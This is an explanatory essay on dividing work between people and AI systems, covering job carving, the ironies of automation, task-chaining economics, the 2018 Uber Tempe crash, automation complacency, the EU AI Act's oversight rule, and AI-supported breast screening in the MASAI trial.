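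For example, a clerk at the builders' merchant who matches every invoice may notice that one supplier keeps charging for bricks it hasn't delivered. If AI takes the typed invoices, the clerk sees only some of that supplier's bills and may miss the pattern. Nobody gave the AI the task of noticing such patterns, because it was never on anyone's list. Even a job developer who writes a careful task list could leave it out.

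### The tasks left over

A different problem arises when designers don't choose people's tasks at all, because any match between those tasks and what people do well is then a matter of luck. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, describes how designers of industrial plants automated whatever they could and left operators with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" and little support for doing them. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* had already described large computer systems whose operators mainly handled functions that had proved infeasible to automate.

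Bainbridge argues that removing the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder. An experienced operator can move an industrial process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may be a beginner again by the time it fails. The process is also likely to behave oddly at that point and need more skill than usual.

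Operators also need to know what has just been happening. Bainbridge notes that people who controlled a plant manually might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who suddenly has to take over from a machine gets no such preparation. Similarly, a clerk who receives one difficult invoice from an AI system may know nothing about the twenty before it.

Job carving usually avoids this problem because a job developer talks to the people on both sides of the division of work. The energy auditor kept the parts of his job he liked. The designers Bainbridge described started with the machine and left the operator whatever tasks remained.

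In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend her argument to the field's other usual remedies, including training and procedures. Like her, they use "irony" to mean a solution that makes the problem bigger.

### What survives of the list

Fitts himself came to think that making a list had been a trap. The list's defenders reply that the critics have offered nothing as simple to replace it. Asking how people and machines can work together is sensible, but an engineer still has to decide whether to automate a particular task, and can at least get an answer from the list.

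The 1951 report also anticipated many later objections. Fitts and colleagues warned that pilots who relied on the autopilot might lose their skill at flying manually. They doubted that people could monitor automatic machines well, and suggested that machines should monitor people instead. They wanted each person to have active, interesting tasks and a fair share of the work. The list takes up half a page in a report of more than 80, and many people who cite the list have probably not read the rest of the report.

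The comparison is still useful for ruling tasks out. A company shouldn't give handwritten invoices to a system that can't read them, even if doing so would divide the work neatly. But comparing one task at a time leaves out the time it takes to pass work back and forth and the effect on the people who do the remaining tasks.

### Why AI may be best given several steps in a row

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model the first of these costs in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. They treat a job as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step manually, or ask an AI system to do it and check the result. The AI can also do several neighbouring steps in a row, passing its work from one to the next, while the person checks only the final result. They call this a chain.

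Suppose a supplier asks the builders' merchant why it hasn't paid an invoice. Somebody has to find the documents, work out why they disagree and draft a reply. Each time the clerk gives one of these steps to the AI, the clerk spends one minute handing it over and three minutes checking the result. The clerk repeats this until the result is right, so a step takes 4 / *q* minutes on average, where *q* is the AI's chance of success on each attempt.

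| Step | Clerk alone | AI's chance of success | AI with a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the documents | 10 minutes | 95% | 4.2 minutes |
| Work out why they disagree | 3 minutes | 80% | 5 minutes |
| Draft a reply | 10 minutes | 95% | 4.2 minutes |

Taking each step separately, the clerk should do the middle one and give the AI the other two. The whole job then takes 11.4 minutes, compared with 23 if the clerk does everything. But if the AI does all three steps in a chain, the clerk hands over and checks the work only once per attempt. The expected time is

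4 / (0.95 × 0.80 × 0.95) = 5.5 minutes.

The clerk is faster and more accurate than the AI at the middle step, but giving that step to the AI halves the total time, because doing it manually would interrupt the chain and add another handover and check. In this example, the chain remains faster as long as the AI succeeds at the middle step at least 39% of the time.

This result depends heavily on how long the final check takes. Demirer and colleagues assume that checking a chain takes no longer than checking its last step. That may be true of a draft whose faults are obvious, but here the clerk might have to reopen the documents to see whether the explanation is right. If the final check took more than about seven minutes instead of three, the clerk should go back to doing the middle step.

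The model also assumes that the clerk catches every mistake. If the clerk caught only half of them, about 16% of the replies from the three-step chain would be wrong, compared with 5% if the clerk did the middle step. The chain would even look faster, at 4.6 minutes, because the clerk would accept bad work instead of sending it back. Some management consultants accepted GPT-4's wrong advice, which suggests that this is a real danger.

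A third assumption is that each new attempt has the same chance of success, however often the AI has already failed. Current models tend to fail the same questions repeatedly, so a clerk might send a case back several times and still have to do it by hand. A sensible rule would be to stop retrying after one or two failures.

Even with these reservations, the order of steps clearly matters. In one of Demirer and colleagues' examples, a person needs five minutes to do any step and one minute to manage each AI attempt. The AI always succeeds at the easy half of the steps but only 10% of the time at the hard half. A ten-step job takes 30 minutes if easy and hard steps alternate, but 26 if the easy ones come first, because the AI can then do all five in a single attempt. Preparing a lecture involves many easy steps in a row, whereas tutoring mixes them with responses to the student.

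Demirer and colleagues also looked for this pattern in actual use by combining a US database of occupational tasks with human ratings of what AI could do and Anthropic's data on how people use its models. The tasks people gave to AI tended to be next to each other. People used AI for a smaller share of an occupation's suitable tasks when those tasks were scattered, and they were more likely to use it for a given kind of task when they also used it for the neighbouring ones. A GPT model ordered each occupation's tasks, so the sequences may not match how people work. The results fit the theory, but they don't establish that chains saved anyone time.

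### Handovers between people

Passing work from one person to another also takes time, which matters for job carving. In Demirer and colleagues' model, a worker's pay depends on all the skills a job needs, even while the worker is doing the easiest part. Having a highly skilled person do long, simple tasks is therefore expensive, which is the economic argument for giving the auditor an assistant.

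One of their examples has a simple step that takes four units of time and a skilled step that takes two. The skilled step needs twice as much skill as the simple one, and handing over the work takes five units of time. One worker doing both steps costs 36 in the model's units and two workers cost 26, so splitting the job is worthwhile even though the handover takes longer than either step.

If AI then reduces both steps to two hours of work needing the lower level of skill, one worker costs 16 and two cost 18, so it becomes cheaper to give both steps to one worker again. Demirer and colleagues suggest that AI may reduce specialization in this way, although their model also allows the opposite. An auditor who could photograph appliance labels and have AI copy the data might no longer have a business reason to give that work to Carmen. AI could therefore remove some of the tasks that job developers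 now use to carve jobs.

### Whether skilled staff gain

People who argue for carving out routine tasks usually say that it also benefits the workers who keep the remaining tasks. According to BASE, skilled workers can spend more time on work that needs their training, which improves productivity and profits. This is plausible, and the pharmacists at the Richmond hospital seem to have benefited when Damien took over checking their medicines. But BASE supports the general claim with its garage example and gives no figures on output or on how the mechanics felt about the change.

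Whether employees benefit depends on what fills the time AI saves. Suppose someone at a call centre handles 30 easy calls of five minutes and 10 hard ones of 20 minutes each day. If AI takes the easy calls and the working day stays the same length, they will handle 17 or 18 hard calls instead of 10. A manager who counts calls will see output fall from 40 a day to fewer than 18, although the employee is working just as long on harder problems. The employee benefits only if the company changes the target and leaves some time to recover.

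Some people would enjoy such a day, and difficulty alone may not cause strain. Bainbridge cites a preliminary 1979 study of control systems by Ekkers and colleagues, in which operators tended to have less stress and better health when the process was complex, when it was easy to control, and when they had clear information. Stress was higher where the process changed quickly or operators often had to take actions that they couldn't carry out directly from their controls. These were correlations in industrial plants, so they are weak evidence about offices using AI, but they suggest that staff who receive the hard cases need good information and the authority to resolve them.

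Checking can also add to the operator's workload. In another study Bainbridge cites, a system performed worse with computer assistance because the operator made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer's. She also knew of a plant where the operators evidently preferred controlling the process to watching a machine do it, and managers had to be present at night to stop them from switching to manual.

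A company can gain from AI even when its skilled staff lose. In another of Demirer and colleagues' examples, AI raises the expected time for a task from five hours to eight but lets someone with a fifth of the skill do it, so the labour cost falls from 25 to 8. The company saves money by replacing the expert with someone cheaper rather than freeing the expert for better work. The example assumes that the cheaper worker can recognize a correct answer, which is doubtful for many expert tasks.

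Redesigning a job for a disabled worker doesn't always take routine work away from colleagues, either. Sometimes they take on the tasks the worker can't do, and BASE wants the employer to share these tasks fairly across the team. Whether the colleagues are better off depends on what they give up in exchange. The Spanish trial surveyed participants, families and caseworkers, but not colleagues, so its results don't show how such exchanges usually turn out.

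People can also learn difficult tasks by doing routine ones. Fitts and colleagues found that most control centres had introduced new boards for tracking flights, which stopped assistants from seeing what the controllers were doing. The assistants could no longer learn much on the job, and the authorities thought they might have to open special schools to train them. Bainbridge had a similar worry that automated plants still relied on people who had learned to run them manually, and that their successors would not have that experience.

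She suggests letting operators control the process themselves for a short time each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. The builders' merchant could similarly keep a tenth of its typed invoices for a trainee. At 40 invoices a month, this would add £32 to a bill of £680, assuming the trainee cost no more and made no more mistakes than the clerk.

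## The Tempe crash: a human backstop with little to do

In 2018, Uber relied on people to monitor its self-driving test cars, the kind of task that Fitts and colleagues had doubted people could do well. On the evening of 18 March, one of these cars struck and killed 49-year-old Elaine Herzberg (KPBS, 2019) as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

Uber's system drove the car while an operator sat in the driver's seat as the human backstop. Her job was to watch the road, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake, and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras. The times below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

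| Seconds before impact | System's classification of Herzberg | Predicted path | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, alternately | Along the next lane or stationary | Looking down |
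| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Hears an alert |
| 0.02 | | | Steers left |

The system detected Herzberg early enough to stop but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber knew people did this. It used motorized dummies to train its operators for it, and operators told investigators they routinely encountered such pedestrians.

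Uber had set a task boundary for the system, which could drive only on roads Uber had mapped in advance, at up to 45 mph, and not on highways or in heavy rain or snow. The crash happened within these limits. They covered roads and weather but not the behaviour of other people, so they didn't keep the system away from a situation it couldn't handle.

### Why the car did not brake

By the time the system recognized an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it could avoid a collision only by braking harder than its limit of 7 metres per second squared. In an emergency, Uber's software held back from braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay also gave the operator time to take over, but the car didn't alert her when the delay began.

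After the delay, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent a crash, not to make one less severe. Braking could no longer prevent this one, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact. The alert was a form of escalation, but it came far too late for a person to act on.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Volvo's system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo so both systems could run together.

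### The operator and the company

The operator told investigators that her phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. But the tablet recorded no activity, and her account with a video service was streaming a television show throughout the drive. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time to stop.

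Until about five months before the crash, each car carried one person to watch the road and another to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, because a new tablet had made the recording easier and the change let the company run more cars. Neither reason concerned whether the car could drive safely with less supervision, which a job coach would establish before fading support.

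According to the NTSB, the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. The agency lists Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators and its lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to check a system less when it is usually right, as contributing factors. The others were Arizona's limited oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs.

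It is debatable whether the operator's failure should come first. She knew that Uber banned phones, and watching a show for the whole drive is more than a momentary lapse. But the NTSB concludes that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and Uber's safety plan depended on their doing it well. Uber also had some warning. In the 11 months to February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, even though it seldom checked the videos from inside its cars, usually only after someone reported a problem. It fired nine and retrained the rest.

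Nothing in the operator's record suggested that she was a particular risk. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving, and Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, saw complacency in both her behaviour and Uber's decision to remove the second operator, each of which followed a long period in which little had gone wrong.

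### Why people stop checking

Complacency can appear within half an hour in a laboratory. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) asked 40 people to use a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel while an automated routine was meant to detect malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between low and high every 10 minutes for others.

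After about 20 minutes, people were much worse at noticing the automation's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. But when monitoring was their only task, they noticed failures very efficiently in both cases. Complacency therefore seems to depend on other work competing for attention.

This finding does not fit the Tempe crash well, because the operator's main task was monitoring. Perhaps people can monitor a system for half an hour in an experiment but find something else to do when they have to do it every working day. The operator's show was playing before she reached a public road, so her attention did not simply fade during that drive. If the cause was complacency, it had probably developed over earlier trips.

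Most people who check AI at work do have other tasks, so the experiment's results may apply better to them than to the operator. Their checking may also get worse as the AI improves, since people are less likely to notice a failure when failures are rare. Suppose the AI at the builders' merchant matches 400 typed invoices a month and gets 2% wrong. If the clerk who checks them misses a quarter of the eight mistakes, two get through. An update then halves the error rate, and the clerk, who now sees fewer mistakes, starts to miss 60% of them. An average of 2.4 of the four mistakes then get through each month, slightly more than before the update.

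### Taking over from a machine

A human backstop may also have to take over the work when the automation stops. In a 1995 experiment, people did a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. When the system failed, people who had lost track of the situation took longer to make decisions. The researchers linked this loss of awareness to the change from active to passive work, and found that it depended on how much control people had kept.

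A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that compared degrees of automation. It counted a system as more automated if it took on more of four stages of work (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) or left people less to do within a stage. Routine performance was usually better with more automation (average rank correlation 0.51). In the nine experiments that tested people after the automation had failed, performance was worse with more automation (−0.34).

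The trade-off was strongest when the automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. For the merchant, that would mean going from software that highlights a mismatch on an invoice to software that recommends whether to pay. In experiments that compared these two kinds of system, the correlations were 0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a failure. The second figure comes from only two experiments, so it is weaker evidence than its size suggests.

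Jamieson and Skraaning object in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that most of the 18 experiments gave students simple laboratory tasks. Only four used other participants, such as pilots and air traffic controllers, and of those only the one with air traffic controllers measured how well people took over. The degree of automation made no difference there. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they then tested the prediction on expert operators in a realistic simulator and did not find the trade-off. Defenders of the meta-analysis replied that the simulation and its measures were too limited to support that conclusion.

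The trade-off is therefore reasonably well supported for beginners doing simple tasks, but not for experts doing complex work. Many people who check AI fall in between, because they know the work but are new to supervising a machine. Research on drivers is also inconclusive. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some earlier studies found drivers looked away from the road much more when the car was partly driving itself, but that this result was not consistent.

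### Checking a language model's advice

Someone reviewing an AI's written advice can take their time, unlike someone watching a road. Reviewers still miss mistakes, as management consultants did when they accepted GPT-4's wrong recommendation. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues found something similar in a 2025 randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. One group's suggestions were all correct, but the researchers had put errors into three of the other group's six.

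Physicians who received correct suggestions scored 85% on average, and those who received some faulty ones scored 73%. This gap does not show how much harm the bad advice did, because the first group also had more good advice. The trial would have needed a third group without AI to separate the effects of good and bad advice.

People advised by an AI may overlook a problem because the AI didn't mention it, or they may follow a wrong recommendation. A 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reports both errors among experts and beginners, and in teams and individuals. It concludes that training and instructions do not prevent them. It also finds that practice alone does not overcome complacency, which makes the operator's 73 earlier trips less reassuring.

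### Losing the skill to check

A human backstop can stay alert and still fail if they have lost the skill they need, as Bainbridge warned about industrial operators. The best-known recent evidence concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for growths called adenomas, some of which can become cancerous. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas. The centres still did some examinations without AI, so the researchers could compare doctors' unaided results before and after its introduction.

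In the three months before the centres introduced AI, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 unaided examinations. The difference of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

The study does not establish that AI caused the decline, because it was not a randomized trial of exposure to AI and something else may have changed at the same time. The patients in the second period may have been less likely to have adenomas, and the centres were also doing many more examinations, which may have left doctors more tired or rushed. Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have become less attentive without the AI, which might be easier to reverse. The study is still a good reason to keep measuring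 unaided performance.

### What helps

Giving people a more active part in the work is a plausible remedy. The 2014 meta-analysis recommends keeping them involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever they may have to take over. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) had already explored this idea by testing arrangements between fully manual and fully automatic control. At the merchant, the AI could show the invoice and delivery note side by side and leave the clerk to decide whether they match. This would give up some of the time saved, and there is little evidence that it would keep an experienced clerk alert.

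The merchant could also plant mistakes. In their 1993 experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues found that people stayed more alert when the automation's reliability varied, and planted mistakes might have a similar effect without making the AI worse. Airports already do something like this by adding images of fake weapons to the X-rays that security staff examine. The evidence for doing this with AI is indirect, since the experiment varied how often the automation failed and did not test planted mistakes.

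Planted mistakes also measure how well the backstop works. If the merchant plants 20 false matches and the clerk catches 15, the clerk's estimated catch rate is 75%. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be from about 50% to 90%, so the merchant would need to combine several months' results. The planted mistakes would also have to resemble the AI's real ones, because a clerk who spots a wrong total may still miss a plausible invoice for bricks that never arrived.

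The Tempe crash offers weaker support for rotation and rest breaks. At the time, Uber required a break after at most four and a half hours of driving. It later limited operators to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a break after two. The Tempe operator had been driving for only about 45 minutes, so the new limits would have made no difference. Preventing the decline that Parasuraman and colleagues observed would require a break about every 20 minutes, which few employers could arrange.

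Uber also brought back the second operator and installed a camera that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds. The camera resembles Fitts and colleagues' suggestion that machines should monitor people. It would probably have caught someone watching a show, but a person can look at the road and still miss a hazard. A second person helps only if they don't make the same mistake, and the 2010 review found that teams can be biased too. The NTSB says only that these changes begin to address the problem.

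Training might work better if it included failures. Some research suggests that people supervise automation differently once they have experienced it going wrong, but none of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used such training. For now, the strongest case is for adding an automatic safeguard, like the Volvo's own brakes. The merchant could have a simple program block payment whenever an invoice's quantities differ from those on the delivery note, however busy the clerk is. The program wouldn't catch every mistake, but it would work just as well when the AI was usually right.

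### The EU's rule on human oversight

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able, as far as is appropriate, to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

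The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems. The EU has since moved to postpone this to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on AI. This is sensible, but if *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is right that instructions don't prevent the problem, awareness won't be enough. The article sets no minimum for how many mistakes a person must catch and does not explicitly require anyone to measure how many they do catch. Uber's operator would have met many of its conditions, although the Act leaves cars to separate rules. She had at least three weeks of training, had learned the system's limits, and could take control at any moment by steering or braking.

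## Breast screening in Sweden: sorting cases by risk

Uber's operator had to watch the road equally closely throughout every trip. People can instead give most of their attention to the cases where something is likely to be wrong. Researchers tested this approach in Sweden's breast screening programme, in a randomized trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence).

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram. The second reading seldom changes the result. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one extra cancer for about every 2,300 second readings. Many countries are also short of breast radiologists. If AI could pick out the scans where a second reader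 is most likely to help, the rest could each have just one reader.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other group, an AI system called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read scans scored 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 or more, they first read the scan unaided and then switched on marks showing suspicious areas.

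A radiologist therefore read every scan. The AI only determined how much checking each scan received, and never cleared a woman or called her back for tests. This made its failures easy to handle, because the 342 scans it failed to analyse got the standard double reading.

### Cancers, false alarms and workload

| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
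| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers that surfaced between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) found that radiologists using AI detected 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Only 7.2% of scans scored 10, so nearly all the others had one reader instead of two. The 44% reduction is in readings, not hours, so the time saved would be smaller if high-risk scans take longer to read.

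It is less clear why the radiologists found more cancers. The marks may have drawn their attention to things they would otherwise have missed. The scores may also have changed how they read the scans. Hernström and colleagues wanted radiologists to be more ready to suspect cancer in a high-risk scan and less ready to suspect it in a low-risk one. The trial tested the sorting, scores and marks together, so it can't separate their effects. The sorting explains the saved readings, but the scores and marks may have contributed more to the extra detections.

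The radiologists also prevented many false alarms. Their instructions were to recall every woman whose scan was in the highest 1% for risk, unless the AI's finding was obviously wrong, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women. Recalling all 655 would have added about 400 recalls, increasing the total by more than a third.

### Cancers between screenings

Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have harmed the woman. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which screening doesn't find and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* that the rate was 12% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20% in return for the saved work,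 so the new method passed, but the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

Sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. This measure counts every cancer found at screening, so finding more harmless cancers would also raise it.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a paper by an expert panel, suggests that the extra cancers reflect a real benefit, because most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. The lowest-grade cancers still confined to the milk ducts, which are the most likely to be harmless, did not increase either. But 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were the lowest grade. And while screening with AI found 76 more cancers, only about 11 fewer surfaced in the following two years, so most of the 76 would have gone undetected for at least that long without AI.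 If AI found them early, the AI group should have fewer cancers at later screenings, though the difference will be smaller if many were harmless.

The trial used one version of one AI system in one part of Sweden. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares that version with a newer one on Norwegian scans. The newer version gave 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening a score of 10, up from 87.1% with the older version. Both versions gave that score to only about 45% of interval cancers. A screening programme that updates its software should therefore check again which scans need two readers.

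England is now running a much larger trial of nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* welcomes the trial but warns that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

### When to send a case to a person

Job carving divides a job by task: Carmen does the measuring and the auditor runs the tests. In MASAI, reading a mammogram remained a single task, and the programme divided the cases instead. Dividing cases can work where AI is reliable on many cases of a task but not all.

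Sorting cases by risk requires a score that separates the easy cases from the hard ones. Language models are often poor at evaluating their own work, but a risk score doesn't have to rely on a model's stated confidence. Transpara's developers trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations, with biopsy results for over 10,000 cancers.

An organization that lets AI decide some cases alone can use a simple rule. It should send a case to a person when

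*p*(AI) × *C* > *h* + *p*(person) × *C*,

where *p*(AI) and *p*(person) are the chances that each makes a mistake on that case, *C* is the cost of a mistake and *h* is the cost of a person's time. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, use the same trade-off for chest X-rays and put a radiologist's time at $10 per patient.

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 scans to read. Having a person read a scan costs £10, and a mistake costs £1,000 whether the person or the AI makes it. Under the rule, the person should take a scan only if the AI's chance of a mistake is more than one percentage point (£10 / £1,000) higher than the person's.

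| AI's confidence | Scans | AI's error rate | Person's error rate | Cost per scan: AI | Cost per scan: person | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 7,000 | 0.5% | 1% | £5 | £20 | AI |
| Medium | 2,000 | 3.5% | 3% | £35 | £40 | AI |
| Low | 1,000 | 20% | 10% | £200 | £110 | Person |

| Arrangement | Mistakes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 305 | £305,000 |
| People decide everything | 230 | £330,000 |
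| Cases divided by the rule | 205 | £215,000 |

Dividing the cases is cheaper than either alternative and leads to fewer mistakes, although people read only a tenth of the scans. The AI keeps the 2,000 medium-confidence scans, even though people would read them slightly more accurately, because having people read them would cost £20,000 and prevent ten mistakes that would cost £10,000 in total. If each mistake cost £5,000, the accuracy gain needed to justify using people would fall to 0.2 percentage points, and these scans should go to people.

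The answer therefore depends on how heavily to weigh a mistake, which may be hard to agree on, particularly when the mistake could mean a missed cancer. A hospital would also need separate weights for missed disease and false alarms. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, radiologists' decisions implied that they typically considered a false alarm about half as bad as a missed finding.

The rule also treats people's error rates as fixed. They may change once the AI takes the easy cases, because a reader who sees only difficult scans may get tired or start to see disease that isn't there.

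### When the AI's confidence is wrong for one group

Now suppose that 500 of the 7,000 high-confidence scans come from a clinic with an older scanner. The AI is just as confident about them but gets 5% wrong. It makes 25 mistakes on these scans and 10 on the other 6,500.

That is still 35 mistakes in 7,000, the 0.5% the hospital expected. A check of the AI's overall accuracy would show no problem, and the total cost would still be £215,000. But the older clinic's patients would face an error rate more than 30 times as high as other patients in the same confidence band. A person reading all of the older clinic's 500 scans would make only about five mistakes, which is 20 fewer than the AI, and the hospital would save £15,000 even after paying for the reading.

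The hospital could discover this by having people read a sample of the scans that the AI decided with high confidence. A random sample of 70 would include only about five from the older clinic and would probably miss the problem. A sample of 100 from that clinic alone should contain about five mistakes, where the hospital expected at most one. But to take a targeted sample like this, the hospital has to suspect the right group and know which patients belong to it.

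In MASAI, the gain in sensitivity was consistent across age groups and levels of breast density. Up to 35% of the women the trial aimed to include had an immigrant background, but it didn't record race or ethnicity, so nobody can check whether the AI worked equally well for different ethnic groups. The design limited the possible harm from a wrongly low score, because one reader still examined the woman's scan.

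### Combining judgments or assigning cases

The rule gives each case to either the AI or a person. An alternative is to show the person the AI's opinion and let them weigh it alongside their own. This might seem better, especially since a doctor often knows things about the patient that the AI doesn't.

Agarwal and colleagues tested this with 227 radiologists, who assessed chest X-rays from past patients at Stanford's hospital. Sometimes the radiologists also saw an AI system's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

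The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. The clinical history, which the AI was not given, did help. The AI's predictions improved radiologists' assessments when they were confident and made the assessments worse when they were uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own. They also treated it as an independent second opinion, although both opinions came largely from the same X-ray. The best-fitting model of their behaviour is roughly

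new log-odds = 0.88 × own log-odds + 0.26 × log of the AI's evidence,

where the odds are the chance that the patient has the condition divided by the chance that they don't.

Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 25%. The AI then makes a prediction that is four times as common in patients with the disease as in patients without it. If that prediction is based only on the same shadow, it adds no information and the radiologist should stay at 25%, but the formula gives 35%. A radiologist who considers a false alarm half as bad as a miss should order a follow-up when the chance is above one in three, so counting the shadow twice would lead to an unnecessary follow-up.

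Given these errors, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that either the AI or a radiologist should handle most cases alone. For one lung finding, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss costs enough, radiologists should be involved in about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction.

The radiologists had only a short introduction to the AI system, which dates from 2019, but 48% of them improved with its help. Better training might make it more worthwhile for radiologists to combine their own judgment with the AI's output. The researchers estimate that someone who combined the two perfectly would be more accurate than the AI alone.

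A second experiment had a similar result. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) asked people online to judge whether statements were true, with help from GPT-4o. The best arrangement let the AI judge the statements it was confident about and gave people the rest. Showing people the AI's assessment of those remaining statements added almost nothing. The researchers later estimated the results with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model. The best arrangement still sent some statements to people, but it was barely more accurate than leaving everything to the AI.

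Radiologists who use an AI system every day may learn to use it better. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned when to trust the AI, or automation complacency may have set in, and we can't tell which from the rejection rate alone. Patient mortality didn't change, which is reassuring, but a small increase in mistakes probably wouldn't show up in mortality.

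In MASAI, radiologists who saw the AI's scores and marks found more cancers than pairs of radiologists without them. This seems to favour combining, but the AI never worked alone in the trial, so the results can't show whether combining is better than assigning.

### AI that decides alone

A few medical systems already decide some cases without a doctor. Some of them screen for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized the first of these, IDx-DR, in 2018. Clinic staff photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to a specialist or recommends another test in 12 months. The FDA authorized it only for adults aged 22 or older who have diabetes and have not already been diagnosed with retinopathy.

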